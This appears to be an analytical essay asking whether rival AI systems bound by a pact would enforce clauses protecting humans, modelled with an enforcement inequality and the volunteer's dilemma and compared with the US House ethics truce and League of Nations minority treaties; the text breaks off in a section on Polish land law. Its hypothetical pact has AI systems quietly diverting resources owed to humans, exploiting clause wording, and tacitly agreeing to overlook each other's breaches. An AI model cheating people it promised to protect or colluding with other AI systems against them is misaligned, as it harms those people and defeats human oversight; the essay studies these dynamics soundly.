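# Why rival AI systems may not enforce treaty clauses that protect humans

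## The pact, the people it protects and the cost of accusing a partner

A treaty is a set of promises between parties, usually states. Most treaties have no police force to enforce them, so the parties watch one another. When one breaks a rule, a party harmed by this may complain, demand compensation or retaliate, which gives each party a reason to keep its promises.

Some treaties also contain promises about people who did not sign them. For instance, a state may promise its neighbours that it will treat a minority within its borders fairly. If it breaks the promise, the minority is harmed. The neighbours have the right to object, but they may have lost nothing, and objecting takes effort and loses them goodwill.

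A similar difficulty could arise with artificial intelligence (AI). *Superintelligence and Law*, an article forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes a future in which AI agents use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with humans and each other. Several powerful AI systems might agree to restrain themselves toward one another, and their agreement might include terms that protect humans. It is unclear who would enforce those terms, because a system that evaded them would harm humans without taking anything from its rivals.

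Humans are not players in a pact between AI systems, which makes it different from the bargain between humans and AIs that Salib and Goldstein (2026) analyse in the Virginia Law Review. They argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, and they propose giving AIs certain legal rights as a way out.

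The problem of enforcement arises only if at least two rival AI systems remain, which may not happen. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is plausible that a single AI would outpace its competitors, or that several would merge or build a common successor.

### An example pact

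Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, each control computing centres, power stations and land, and each could seriously damage the others. They sign a pact with two clauses. The pact binds each signatory and lets it accuse the others of breaking it.

One clause forbids signatories from seizing each other's computing resources. It is a reciprocal clause, meaning that a breach directly harms another signatory. The other, the human clause, requires each signatory to leave the humans in its territory enough energy, land and computing to live well. These humans are absent beneficiaries, meaning that the pact protects them but they are not parties to it and cannot enforce it.

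The systems might accept a clause protecting humans because their developers insisted on it while they still could, or because training left the systems with some regard for people. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would accept one. They point out that two AIs dividing things between themselves have no need to decree that any of it belongs to humans. The example is therefore fairly generous in assuming that humans start with a written promise.

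B can break that promise in two ways. Suppose the pact entitles the towns in B's territory to 100 units of electricity a month. If B delivers 60 and sends the rest to its own computing centres, it commits a letter breach, which is conduct that the wording of the clause forbids. Anyone with a meter can establish this. If B delivers all 100 units, but to a substation far from any town or at a price that nobody in the towns can pay, it commits a spirit breach, which is conduct that the wording allows but that defeats the purpose of the clause. Better drafting could close this gap by naming the place and capping the price, but a capable system trying to keep the electricity could still exploit the hours of delivery, the reliability of the supply or the definition of a town.

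Whether the towns keep their electricity depends on whether B breaks the clause, whether A or C notices, and whether a rival that notices does anything about it. These are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of the Yudkowsky and Soares supplement, argues that humans keep promises partly from a sense of honour, which can hold even after the other side has done its part and has nothing more to offer. It argues that an AI could get the practical benefits of honour without having the emotion. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds, which may make it easier for them than for states to notice a broken promise. But even if B has broken the human clause and A and C both know it, neither will necessarily accuse B.

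### What a rival gains and loses by accusing

An accusation costs A something whether or not it succeeds, and brings A something only if it does. A therefore gains by accusing B when

q(d·r + b) > k + f

On the left, q is the chance that the accusation succeeds, and d is the number of future breaches that a successful accusation would prevent. The spillover loss r is the part of the harm from each of those breaches that falls on another signatory, in this case A. The term b is any other gain that A gets from enforcement, such as a penalty that B must pay to A or progress toward one of A's own aims.

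On the right, k is the cost of proving the breach and imposing a sanction, and f is the forbearance that A loses. Forbearance means overlooking a partner's breach, often in the expectation that the partner will overlook one's own. Once A has accused B, A can expect B to examine A's conduct more closely.

This condition does not include the harm to humans. It gives the same result for A whether a breach leaves one village without power for an evening or starves a province, unless some of the harm also affects A or A cares about the people concerned. If A does care about them, that concern is part of b.

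The same structure appears in contract law. Under the traditional English doctrine of privity, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, even when they made it for somebody else's benefit. The Hong Kong Law Reform Commission, in a report that recommended reform, repeated its English counterpart's complaint that this gives the right to sue to someone who has lost nothing instead of the person who suffered the loss. The Hong Kong report gives the example of Beswick v Beswick, an English case in which a man transferred his business to his nephew in return for a promise to pay the man's widow a weekly sum after his death. The nephew broke the promise. The House of Lords held that the widow could not succeed in her own right because she was not a party to the contract. Her husband's estate could sue, but it could recover only nominal damages because it had lost nothing.

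The judges thought that result unjust and ordered the nephew to perform his promise. They could do so because the widow happened to be the administratrix of the estate, which gave her the right to sue as well as a reason to. The Hong Kong Law Reform Commission noted that other holders of that right may be unable or unwilling to sue, because of the strain and expense, or because they are ill or abroad. In the example pact, A holds the right to enforce, as the estate did, but the people the pact protects do not control A.

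The following numbers, in arbitrary units of value to A, illustrate how large the difference between the clauses can be. A loses 5 units from proof, sanction and lost forbearance together.

| Breach by B | q | d | r | b | Expected gain, q(d·r + b) | Cost, k + f | Does A accuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of A's computing resources | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 18 | 5 | Yes |
| Letter breach of the human clause | 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 5 | No |
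| Spirit breach of the human clause | 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 5 | No |

A is just as likely to win an accusation over the letter breach as one over the seizure, but in the letter breach it has no losses of its own to prevent. Once r is zero, d drops out of the sum as well, so an accusation that would stop five hundred further breaches is worth no more to A than one that would stop none. The usual reason for acting early against a cheat is that he will otherwise cheat again, but this gives a rival no reason to act if the cheating does not hurt it.

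The chance of success also falls for a spirit breach, because B can point to the wording while A has to argue from the purpose. With no spillover loss, A would accuse B of a spirit breach only if b were above 12.5, compared with about 5.6 for a letter breach. Spillover has a stronger effect because A counts it once for every breach prevented. Even with b at zero, A would act on a spirit breach if r were above 2.5, and on a letter breach if r were above about 1.1, which is little more than a quarter of the loss from a seizure. The result that a rival stays silent when it loses nothing is therefore quite fragile, since a moderate loss may well be enough to make it accuse.

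The drop from 0.9 to 0.4 is invented, but it has a loose parallel at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where states bring complaints about each other's trade policies. *Why Do WTO Complaints Fail?* (2014), a post on a trade-law blog, reports that about 90% of cases ended in a finding of at least one violation. States presumably bring their stronger complaints, so the figure overstates an average accusation's chance of success.

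The trade rules also allow something close to a complaint that a party has breached the spirit of an agreement. According to METI, Japan's economy ministry, Article XXIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers another party's measure "whether or not it conflicts with the provisions" of the agreement. Rulings on such complaints have been rare, and most of the complainants have lost. The complaining state must also consider that a benefit due to it is being impaired, or that an objective of the agreement is being impeded. A rival with no spillover loss would struggle to use the first ground. It could try the second if it had a reason to.

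### Why more signatories need not help

With the numbers in the table, a larger pact would not make humans safer. It would contain more potential accusers, but every rival loses by accusing B over the human clause, so none would do it, whether there is one rival or ten.

The number of rivals in the pact starts to matter when each would gain from enforcement, perhaps because the breach also does them some harm, and when one accusation is enough for all of them. Each rival then prefers that another make the accusation and bear the consequences. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

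Let U be what each rival gains if somebody enforces the clause, and K the cost to the one that does, with U larger than K. A rival that acts gets U − K for certain. A rival that waits gets U if at least one of the others acts, and nothing if none does. Suppose that the rivals are all alike, have no way to settle who goes first, and each act with probability p. Acting and waiting are then equally good when the chance that all the others stay silent equals K/U, which gives, for n rivals,

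p = 1 − (K/U)^(1/(n − 1))

If K is half of U, each of two rivals acts with probability 0.5, and the chance that at least one acts is 0.75. With five rivals, each acts with probability 0.16, and the chance that at least one acts is 0.58. As the group grows further, that chance falls toward 0.5. The example pact has two rivals, since the accused is the third signatory. On this model, adding more similar rivals would make the humans slightly worse off.

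People in the laboratory only partly follow the model. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had 252 students in Zurich play a game in which one player could steal 50 monetary units from each of two or five others. Any victim could pay 25 to recover the money for everyone. Each victim punished the thief 47% of the time when there were two victims and 24% of the time when there were five. But the share of thefts that somebody punished did not differ significantly between the two group sizes, because five people who each act about a quarter of the time punish roughly as many thefts as two who each act about half the time.

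The more useful finding comes from groups in which Przepiorka and Diekmann raised the cost of punishing to 35 for every victim except one. The others almost always left the punishing to that one, who punished 88% of the time in groups with two victims and 73% in groups with five. In the last five rounds they analysed, after players had had time to learn, the figures were 90% and 84%. When a signatory seizes computing resources, the victim stands out in much the same way and has a strong reason to act. When the human clause is broken, no signatory stands out unless one of them cares more about humans or can prove breaches more easily. A new signatory that differed from the rest in either respect would help humans. The victims in the experiment were also in a much better position than A, because they had all lost money and could recover more than punishing cost them.

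States show the same reluctance in trade disputes. Johns and Pelc (2017) report in *Free-Riding on Enforcement in the WTO* that many policies that appear to violate WTO rules go unchallenged, even when their economic impact is significant. They argue that a country gets the full benefit of litigating when it is the only one harmed by a policy, but when several countries are harmed, each waits for another to pay for the litigation.

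Waiting for another signatory to complain also seems sensible. *What is litigation in the world trade organization worth?* estimates that complainants' exports to the defendant, in the sectors concerned, rise by about $7.7 billion in the three years after a panel ruling. Yet the countries that filed the complaint and carried the main costs do not systematically gain more than third parties that did less. All of these countries had exports to lose, whereas the other signatories may have no such stake in a breach of the human clause.

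### How silence becomes a second agreement

The forbearance term f can grow. Suppose A and B are each withholding electricity owed to the humans in their own territory, and each knows about the other. If A accuses B, B can accuse A in return, and both may have to give back electricity they could have kept by staying silent. A sees that B has let A's breaches pass and does the same for B. After enough rounds, the two have a second, unspoken agreement that cancels the human clause and leaves the rest of the pact in force. They would lose more by cancelling the reciprocal clause this way, because a signatory that overlooks a seizure loses its computers.

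How much forbearance a signatory can lose by accusing a partner depends on its own record. Suppose the cost of 5 consists of 2 for proof and sanction and 3 for lost forbearance. A signatory that has always kept the human clause has no breach of its own to hide, so its cost is only 2, and it would accuse B of a letter breach at a b of about 2.3. Once it has broken the clause itself, it needs a b of about 5.6. A signatory that starts to cheat humans therefore also becomes less likely to protect them from the other signatories.

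The United States House of Representatives had an arrangement of this kind for years. The House polices its own members' ethics, and the public, for whose benefit the rules largely exist, depends on somebody filing a complaint. For most of 1997, the House suspended complaints while it considered new ethics rules. That year it also barred outside groups and citizens from filing them, so that only members could accuse members, according to the watchdog group Common Cause. After the suspension ended, members still rarely filed complaints. Babington and Morgan (2004), in *Ethics Truce Frays in House*, reported that party leaders had feared an endless round of retaliation after bruising cases against two Speakers, and that many lawmakers in both parties regarded the truce as still in force seven years later.

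There were accusations elsewhere. Newspapers had described memos in which officers of an energy company discussed steering $56,500 to Republican campaigns in return for legislative help. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, spoke of the chamber's fraying moral fibre, but she also told Babington and Morgan that leaders should not bring ethics charges against members of the other party. *No Room for Cease Fire on Ethics Cases* (2003), published in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, pointed out that her position left very few people who could complain, because outsiders had lost the right and members tended to tolerate their own party's lapses.

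In a March 2004 letter to colleagues, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House ethics committee (formally the Committee on Standards of Official Conduct) disputed much of this. They conceded, however, that members may have held back complaints they believed in good faith to be justified, out of concern that the other side would retaliate against members of their own party. This concern about retaliation corresponds to the term f.

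Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, broke the truce three months later by filing a 187-page complaint against Tom DeLay, the Republican majority leader. Bell had already lost his own primary, so he had unusually little to lose if the other party retaliated. According to Roll Call's *Bell Goes on Attack* (2004), a Democratic staffer thought he was in a position to act "without the ramifications of punishment". Bell may also have filed for private gain, since he blamed his defeat on a redistricting plan that DeLay had pushed, though he denied that this was his motive. The complaint partly succeeded, as the committee admonished DeLay. But the Los Angeles Times' *Ethics Panel Scolds DeLay’s Accuser* reported that the committee also rebuked Bell for exaggerating and warned members that they could face discipline for doing the same.

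It is hard to tell how well founded the fear of retaliation was. A month after Bell's complaint, no Republican had retaliated. Roll Call's *GOP's Fear of Losing Precludes Ethics War* (2004) found that many Republicans privately believed they could not win such a war. But the fear seems to have been enough to keep members quiet, and one complaint did not end it. Roll Call's *Note to Members Don't Backpedal on Ethics Reform* (2008) said the truce apparently still existed.

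Absent beneficiaries were better placed in the House than under the example pact because House members have to face voters and because the House Committee on Standards of Official Conduct could open an inquiry without a complaint. The committee's leaders said it had done so 18 times since 1997, and that two of those cases went on to a formal investigation. A body that can start a case itself does not have to wait for a rival to find accusation worthwhile, but A, B and C have not created one.

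### The assumptions behind the silence

The low figures for the human clause depend on four assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

The first assumption is that there is no spillover loss. This is doubtful even in the example, because B uses the electricity it withholds from the towns to run more of its own computers, which makes it stronger relative to A and C. If b stays at 2, A would accuse B of a letter breach once r passed about 0.7. But A might lose less by withholding electricity from its own towns to keep pace than by accusing B. Cartels are a good test of this assumption because their members have an obvious reason to punish a firm that takes sales from the others and much less reason to punish one that cheats only customers.

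The second assumption is that the signatories care little or not at all about humans. A system that cared a great deal about human welfare would have a large b and would accuse B without any other inducement. Weaker concern might not be enough, particularly for a spirit breach, where b has to be more than twice as large as for a letter breach.

The third assumption is that cheating humans does not damage B's reputation with A and C. If they took it as a sign that B would cheat them next, they would have a reason to act, or at least to trust B less. Yudkowsky and Soares think they would not take it that way. They write that nobody concludes a man is a thief from seeing him take eggs from a hen in his barn, and that an AI could likewise respect the property of other AIs while ignoring that of humans. If AIs could inspect each other's minds, they would have even less need to judge B by how it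 treats humans. The hen comparison fits best where nobody has promised anything about humans, but in the example pact B has given its word to A and C. If a man promised his neighbour in writing to leave the eggs alone and then took them, the neighbour would learn something about how reliably he keeps his promises.

The last assumption is that humans have no standing, which is the right to bring a complaint that the deciding body must consider. With standing, the people harmed could make the accusation themselves, and they would have plenty to gain from it. Contract law has moved in this direction in England, Singapore, New Zealand and elsewhere, through laws that let third parties enforce promises made for their benefit. The minority treaties of the League of Nations, by contrast, left it to states on the League's Council to bring a breach before the Council.

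Standing to bring a complaint would not protect humans if nobody carried out the ruling. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice the big decisions and most of the property, and require the human residents to obey. They predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power regardless of the laws. A human complaint against B would face the same difficulty unless A or C were willing to accept what they would lose by sanctioning B, which is part of k.

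## The League of Nations minority treaties and their reluctant guarantors

The treaties that protected minorities in Europe after the First World War resembled the human clause in the example pact. The minorities benefited from the treaties but were not parties to them, and the only ones who could formally object to a breach were states that usually lost nothing from it. The arrangement lasted about two decades, which is long enough to show how those states used their right to object.

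### Who made the promises and who could enforce them

The peace settlement created new states such as Poland and Czechoslovakia and enlarged others such as Romania. The land they gained contained very large minorities. The victorious Allies made these states promise to treat their minorities fairly as a condition of receiving the land, and imposed the same duties on defeated Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and Turkey. The League of Nations, the international organisation the victors founded to keep the peace, later required similar declarations from several states that wanted to join.

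A United Nations study, *The International Protection of Minorities Under the League of Nations* (1947), counts seventeen states or self-governing territories with such obligations. Germany was the only great power among them, and its obligations applied for fifteen years and only in its part of Upper Silesia, a region divided between Germany and Poland. Most of the promises were one-sided. As Szalayné Sándor points out in *International Law in the Service of the Protection of Minorities*, the Allied powers made no matching pledge about their own minorities.

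The Polish treaty of 28 June 1919 was the model for the others. Poland promised its minorities equality before the law, free use of their languages in private life, business and the press, and the right to run schools at their own expense. The state also had to provide primary teaching in a minority's language in towns and districts where that minority made up a considerable share of the population.

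Article 12 placed these promises under the League's guarantee. Any member of the League Council, a small body on which the great powers had permanent seats, could bring a breach or a danger of one to the Council's attention. The Council could then take "such action and give such direction as it may deem proper and effective". A Council member could also take a dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, whether or not Poland agreed, and the Court's decision would be final. Council members were therefore guarantors, meaning parties responsible for making sure that another party keeps its promise to an absent beneficiary.

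Minorities had no standing to bring a breach of the treaties before the Council. In October 1920 the Council adopted a report by its Italian member, Tommaso Tittoni. Under the report, only Council members had the right to raise a breach, and this right was, in a way, also a duty. Minorities and states outside the Council could petition the League, but a petition only supplied information and could not put the matter before the Council or oblige it to act.

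### An accusation that no government wanted to make

On the day the Council adopted the report, Arthur Balfour, who represented Britain, warned his colleagues that protecting a minority would require one of them to take on "the duty of accusing a State which has not fulfilled its undertakings". According to the United Nations study, governments would probably have been very hesitant to accept such an unpleasant task. The study reports that no Council member ever opened a case on its own initiative, and that every case began with a petition.

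Council members did have some interest in enforcing the treaties. The drafters feared that mistreatment of minorities would cause enmity between states, so a serious breach could spill over into a war that harmed much of Europe. But that loss was distant, uncertain and shared by many states, while any state that spoke up would immediately face the accused government's resentment. Council members therefore faced something close to the volunteer's dilemma.

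The Council partly worked around the problem within days. At the suggestion of Paul Hymans of Belgium, it resolved that its President and two other members would examine each petition together, in groups that became known as Committees of Three. The treaties had mentioned neither these committees nor petitions. Stone (1932), in *Procedure Under the Minorities Treaties*, records that the Council asked its legal advisers to find a formula that would reconcile Hymans's idea with the treaty text. Poland later argued before the Permanent Court that only individual Council members, not a committee, could bring a case, but the Court rejected the argument in 1923.

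With a committee, no government had to volunteer or make an accusation alone. The President chose who would look at the petition, and three governments could then jointly report that the matter deserved attention. But being chosen gave a government no more reason to press the case.

### How the League handled a petition

A petition went first to the League's Secretary-General, who decided whether it was receivable, meaning fit for examination. It had to concern the protection of minorities under the treaties, come from a reliable and named source, avoid violent language, and contain something that no recent petition had covered. It could not ask for the minority's political separation from the state.

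The Secretary-General then sent the petition to the accused government, which had three weeks to say whether it would reply and two months to write the reply. The government could also dispute the decision that the petition was receivable. From 1923 the petition and the reply normally went only to members of the Council.

A Committee of Three considered the petition and the government's reply in private. It never heard petitioners in person or sent anyone to investigate, although the League's Minorities Section usually prepared a short report for it. Petitioners did not see the government's reply. Lucien Wolf, secretary of the Joint Foreign Committee, a British Jewish body with long experience of such petitions, objected to this in a 1929 letter published by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. He recalled that in the League's first four years petitioners had been able to learn what governments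 said in reply. He argued that the committees struggled to reach accurate conclusions because nobody with knowledge of the facts could test the government's claims. Wolf advocated for petitioners but was not hostile to the committees, and he opposed a proposal to hand their work to the whole Council.

The committee could refer the case to the Council or drop it. Most often the information was too unclear for either, so the committee negotiated informally with the accused government. Stone notes that no Council resolution gave the committees this function, which grew out of Council members' freedom to hold friendly conversations with the state concerned. If the government offered enough, the committee closed the case. Wolf complained that nothing guaranteed the government would keep its word. Any Council member who disagreed with a committee could still raise the matter alone, but the United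 Nations study found that in practice members did not use this right.

Cases that reached the Council became public. A Council member, called the rapporteur, studied the case and tried to find a solution that the accused government would accept. Its acceptance was necessary because the accused state sat on the Council for the case, with the same rights as the other members, and decisions had to be unanimous. The petitioners had no seat. In the example pact, this would be like letting B veto a finding that it had broken the human clause.

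The accused state's vote does not fully explain the weak enforcement, because that state could not veto a lawsuit. In most cases, a single Council member could have obtained a binding judgment from the Permanent Court. The United Nations study counts only three such lawsuits, one of which ended in a judgment. Germany brought all three on behalf of Germans in Poland. According to the study, lawsuits were rare because only states could sue and many governments preferred discreet advice to public condemnation. Those governments thought condemnation would embitter relations and supply propaganda to people who wanted to redraw the borders.

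### Why the committees excluded the states that cared most

In June 1925 the Council barred the accused state, its neighbours and any kin-state from sitting on a Committee of Three. A kin-state is one whose majority shares the nationality or language of a minority living in another state. If the Council's President represented one of the barred states, an earlier President took their place.

This made the committees more impartial. Germany, which joined the League and took a permanent Council seat in 1926, wanted to recover land it had lost to Poland. Few people in Warsaw would have accepted a German judgment on how Poland treated its Germans. According to the United Nations study, Germany did not want these minorities to be satisfied and often tried to keep their discontent alive.

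But the rule also removed the governments with the strongest motive to press a complaint. In the enforcement condition, a kin-state has a large b because it gains from enforcement even when the breach does it no direct harm. The remaining governments had less to gain and could still offend the accused state. The right to sue in the Permanent Court rested on similar reasoning. According to the United Nations study, its purpose was to leave the initiative to governments responsible for the general interest rather than those with a direct interest in the case. Governments without a direct interest may well judge fairly, but they have little reason to bring a case.

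Kin-states were also unreliable protectors. *Poland's Strategy to Neutralize the German Minority's Petitions* (Chałupczak, 2012) describes how Poland's foreign ministry supervised the petitions that the Polish minority in Germany sent to the League. Polish diplomats drafted them, and the minority's organisations collected the evidence. The ministry gave priority to complaints that suited the Polish state. Under one of its rules, petitions should not demand anything that Poland could not grant its own German minority.

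At the start of the 1930s the ministry feared that two German petitions would lead to a thorough examination of Poland's record, so it requested as many Polish complaints from Upper Silesia as possible. In January 1934, after Germany had announced that it was leaving the League, the two countries signed a declaration renouncing violence against each other. The Polish organisations in Germany stopped pressing their case at the Council, as the ministry wished. Chałupczak attributes the change to relations between Warsaw and Berlin, not to any settlement of the minority's grievances.

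Even so, having a kin-state seems to have helped minorities get a hearing. Apart from Germany's three lawsuits, the Court considered five requests from the Council for advice on minority questions. All eight concerned minorities with a kin-state: Germans in Poland, Poles in Danzig and Greeks in Albania. None concerned Ukrainians, who had no kin-state in the League. Yet by January 1931 Ukrainians had sent 63 petitions, while Poles and Greeks had sent 30 each, according to figures that Chałupczak cites. The comparison is rough, partly because a special convention gave Germans and Poles in Upper Silesia additional ways to complain, including a right to petition the Council directly.

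### Germany's complaint against Poland

The 1925 rule kept kin-states off the committees, but a kin-state with a Council seat could still raise a case itself. Germany did so in late 1930, which casts doubt on the claim that no Council member ever had.

The complaint followed an election campaign in which, according to many reports, Poles had terrorised the German minority in Polish Upper Silesia. The Spectator's *Elections in Polish Upper Silesia* (1930) reported that the German government had complained to the League Council. By the end of the year Germany had sent three Notes complaining that people of German origin had lost their votes, according to a cable in *Germany and Poland*, from Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. In January 1931 the German foreign minister, Julius Curtius, protested to the Council about violent intimidation. The Polish minister blamed an anti-Polish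 campaign in Germany and said Poland had already punished a number of the culprits, according to Papers Past's *A Protest from Germany*.

Two days later the Council unanimously adopted the conclusions of its Japanese rapporteur. Papers Past's *Germans in Poland* reports that he considered the incidents serious and widespread enough to justify the opinion that Poland had infringed the minorities convention in many cases. Time magazine reported that the Council also privately accepted assurances that the governor of Polish Upper Silesia would lose his post. The procedure could therefore produce a public finding against a state when the accuser was determined.

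The word "never" can be defended on a technicality, because the Spectator wrote that Germany had used the special German–Polish agreement on Upper Silesia, which was similar to the minority treaty but separate from it. However, a question in Hansard (1931), the official report of the British Parliament, describes the Council's resolution as also covering Poznan and Pomorze, two provinces outside Upper Silesia. Germany's complaint therefore seems to have gone beyond the special agreement, unless separate petitions had brought in those provinces. Either way, Germany was the minority's kin-state and had territorial grievances against Poland. The claim may still hold for Council members that had no such interest.

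The Irish Free State was one of those members. Two weeks before the Council met, Joseph P. Walshe, a senior Irish official, described his minister's plans in *Letter from Joseph P. Walshe to Diarmuid O'Hegarty* (1931). The minister intended to oppose any attempt by the Council to shirk the issue. If Poland had no serious answer, Walshe thought the Council should recommend moving the governor elsewhere, suppressing the organisation responsible and compensating the injured. His main reason was that the trouble could lead to war in Europe, a spillover loss.

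But the minister would avoid a strong stand on Polish–German relations in general, because it would mark the Irish as supporters of revising the Treaty of Versailles. "At present we cannot afford to do so," Walshe wrote. Ireland was ready to support a charge that Germany had already made, but was careful not to look like Germany's partner. When the most active accuser also wanted to move the borders, other governments that showed concern for the minority risked appearing to support the accuser's plans.

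### What the petition figures can show

The League published no annual statistics on petitions until 1929. The figures below, from the United Nations study, cover the following decade. Each year runs from June to May.

| Year | Petitions received | Receivable | Examination completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 57 | 31 | 29 |
| 1930–31 | 204 | 73 | 32 |
| 1931–32 | 101 | 80 | 48 |
| 1932–33 | 57 | 37 | 37 |
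| 1933–34 | 68 | 50 | 46 |
| 1934–35 | 46 | 35 | 37 |
| 1935–36 | 19 | 13 | 51 |
| 1936–37 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 1937–38 | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| 1938–39 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 585 | 338 | 298 |

Few petitions reached the Council. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, told Parliament in July 1937 that the League had accepted 122 petitions as receivable from 1932 to 1936, excluding supplementary ones, and that sixteen had reached the Council's agenda (Hansard, 1937). Seventeen of the 122 were still under examination. Of the other 105, about two-thirds had ended with a finding that no breach had been established, and in the rest the petitioners had received some form of satisfaction.

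*Upper Silesia*, an entry in a Max Planck encyclopedia of international law, gives a much lower rate, with 16 of 758 admissible petitions reaching the agenda, apparently over the whole period. That is hard to reconcile with Eden's figure of 16 in five years, or with Chałupczak's estimate that 12 petitions from Poles in Germany reached the agenda between 1922 and 1937. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but every count puts it well below a fifth.

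A low rate of referral does not by itself prove that the guarantors neglected their duty. Some petitions were trivial or unfounded, and others repeated a complaint that a committee was already considering. The committees also tried to settle cases before they reached the Council. On Eden's figures, about 35 petitions ended in some satisfaction, more than twice the sixteen that reached the Council's agenda. Even if all sixteen were among the 35, about nineteen petitions achieved something without the Council taking them up. A government might well concede a point in private to avoid a public hearing, so the threat of referral could work without the committee carrying it out.

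The same low rate would appear if committees were dropping sound complaints to avoid trouble. Because they met in private and could publish a result only with the accused government's consent, an outsider often could not tell a settlement from a dismissal. The finding that nobody had established a breach is also less reassuring when the petitioner could not answer the government's evidence. According to the United Nations study, committees and the Council rejected some petitions because they concerned insignificant matters, others because the facts would have been extremely hard to verify, and others because pressing the matter seemed likely to do more harm than good. The last group could include breaches that the guarantors chose to overlook, but the statistics do not show how large that group was.

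The fall in petitions is ambiguous too. The number received fell by almost three-quarters between 1930–31 and 1932–33, before Poland stopped cooperating in 1934. The 1930–31 peak was exceptional, and the Secretary-General rejected most of that year's petitions as not receivable. By the late 1930s the League was receiving only a handful a year, more likely because minorities had lost faith in the procedure than because their treatment had improved.

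### How well the treaties protected minorities

The United Nations study concludes that minorities did not appear to have suffered a regime of persecution anywhere, and that the states on the whole respected their rights despite some abuses. It cites the participation of German parties in Czechoslovakia's government until April 1938 as evidence that minorities could feel reasonably secure.

The study argues that this was due mainly to general political conditions rather than the League's procedure. Some of the bound states, notably Czechoslovakia, had liberal governments that respected human rights. The great powers also agreed on the principle and used their considerable influence in its favour. The procedure could redress some wrongs after the event and reminded governments that others were watching.

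The best defense of the guarantors is that they may have applied pressure privately, which fits the enforcement condition quite well. A private word with a friendly government is much easier than a public accusation, so a guarantor with only a modest concern for a minority may be willing to do only the first. Quiet pressure leaves little trace in the statistics, so if it was common, a record of formal accusations would make the guarantors look more passive than they were.

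However, the study's conclusion is too generous in at least one respect. It counts Germany among the bound states because of Upper Silesia, where the Nazi government applied anti-Jewish laws in 1933 until Franz Bernheim challenged them in a petition. The study also does not compare minorities that had treaty protection with those that did not, so it is hard to know how much the treaties added.

Szalayné Sándor's later account is more pessimistic. She argues that the treaties' effectiveness always depended on the political atmosphere, and that the system had little chance of surviving once the National Socialists took power in Germany. She also stresses that the Council's only sanction was to expel a state from the League, and that in practice it had to ask governments to change their laws. In her view, the politicians who designed the treaties were less interested in preserving minorities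 than in making their assimilation tolerable. The promise to minorities, who were not parties to the treaties, may therefore have been weaker than its wording suggests.

Szalayné Sándor and the United Nations study agree that politics mattered more than procedure. The study mainly credits the favourable political conditions of the 1920s, while she describes what happened when they became unfavourable. If both are right, the guarantee worked best for minorities whose governments were already fairly willing to keep their promises.

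### The price of accusing an ally

The great powers that acted as guarantors were mostly free of minority obligations themselves, which limits how much of their reluctance mutual forbearance can explain. A member of the United States House of Representatives who filed an ethics complaint could expect one in return, but Poland could not accuse Britain or France of breaching a minority treaty, because neither was bound by one. Germany and Poland could accuse each other over Upper Silesia, yet they exchanged complaints for years rather than staying silent, at least until their declaration of 1934.

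A great power that tried to enforce a minority treaty risked losing the goodwill of the accused state. This risk mattered most for France, which counted Poland as an ally against Germany. The events of September 1934 show how far such a guarantor would go.

Poland had long complained that the treaties bound some states and left others free. It had already proposed a general convention that would bind every League member, but states without minority obligations had resisted. They argued that the treaties arose from special circumstances, and that extending them to countries without minority problems would create artificial ones. On 13 September 1934 Józef Beck, Poland's foreign minister, again demanded a general convention before the League Assembly. The League of Nations yearbook for 1934 quotes him as saying that, until such a system existed, Poland was compelled "to refuse, as from to-day,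 all co-operation" with international supervision of its minority obligations. He added that Polish law would continue to protect the minorities.

Britain, France and Italy had all signed the Polish treaty, and their delegates replied the next day. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, said that no country could unilaterally release itself from such obligations. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Polish Action Is Widely Condemned*, he felt that British silence might add to any misunderstanding. According to Papers Past's *Polish Announcement*, Louis Barthou of France supported him, although he called France Poland's friend and ally. Baron Aloisi of Italy was willing to see the treaties revised, but only by legal means.

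Three guarantors openly criticised Poland, which they had seldom done over the treatment of a minority. Poland's announcement affected their own interests, as a breach of a reciprocal clause would, because all three relied on other treaties that a state might also try to abandon. Barthou worried that Beck's example would encourage others to do so.

But the three powers went no further than criticism. Beck answered that the debate had changed nothing and that Poland kept its position, according to the Timaru Herald's *Crisis in League Circles* (1934). The League's yearbook records no further step by the three powers. Each could have taken Poland to the Permanent Court without its consent, yet the United Nations study lists only lawsuits brought by Germany. A lawsuit would have prolonged the quarrel with Poland when Germany had already left the League and was becoming more dangerous. It might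 also have drawn attention to Poland's most awkward question, which was why the guarantors would not accept the same rules.

Other bound states did not immediately follow Poland. Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, allied as the Little Entente, opposed Poland's position on minorities. A year later, however, Romania told the League that it would no longer comment on petitions or take part in the committees. Szalayné Sándor writes that Romania returned to the procedure in 1937 because of the Little Entente's attitude. Pressure from allies could therefore help a minority when those allies wanted the rules to continue, but by 1937 the League was receiving about fifteen petitions a year.

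## Laws neutral in wording that harmed minorities, and who challenged them

A government could get round a minority treaty by passing a law that applied to everyone but mainly harmed the people it had promised to protect. That would be a spirit breach, which a rival in the example pact would expect to be harder to prove than a letter breach. Two disputes under the League system, over farms in Poland and schools in Albania, show how judges treated laws of this kind. A third, over university places in Hungary, never reached the Permanent Court. In the last dispute, over openly anti-Jewish laws in Germany, a member of the minority could take his complaint to the Council himself.

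### A Polish land law that named no nationality

From 1886, Prussia, the largest German state, bought land in its eastern provinces, West Prussia and Posen, and settled Germans on it. The stated aim was to strengthen the German element against "efforts to Polonize the provinces". Some settlers held their farms permanently for a fixed rent, and others leased them for a number of years. After the First World War, most of this land passed to Poland, and the Treaty of Versailles gave Poland all the property the German states had owned there.

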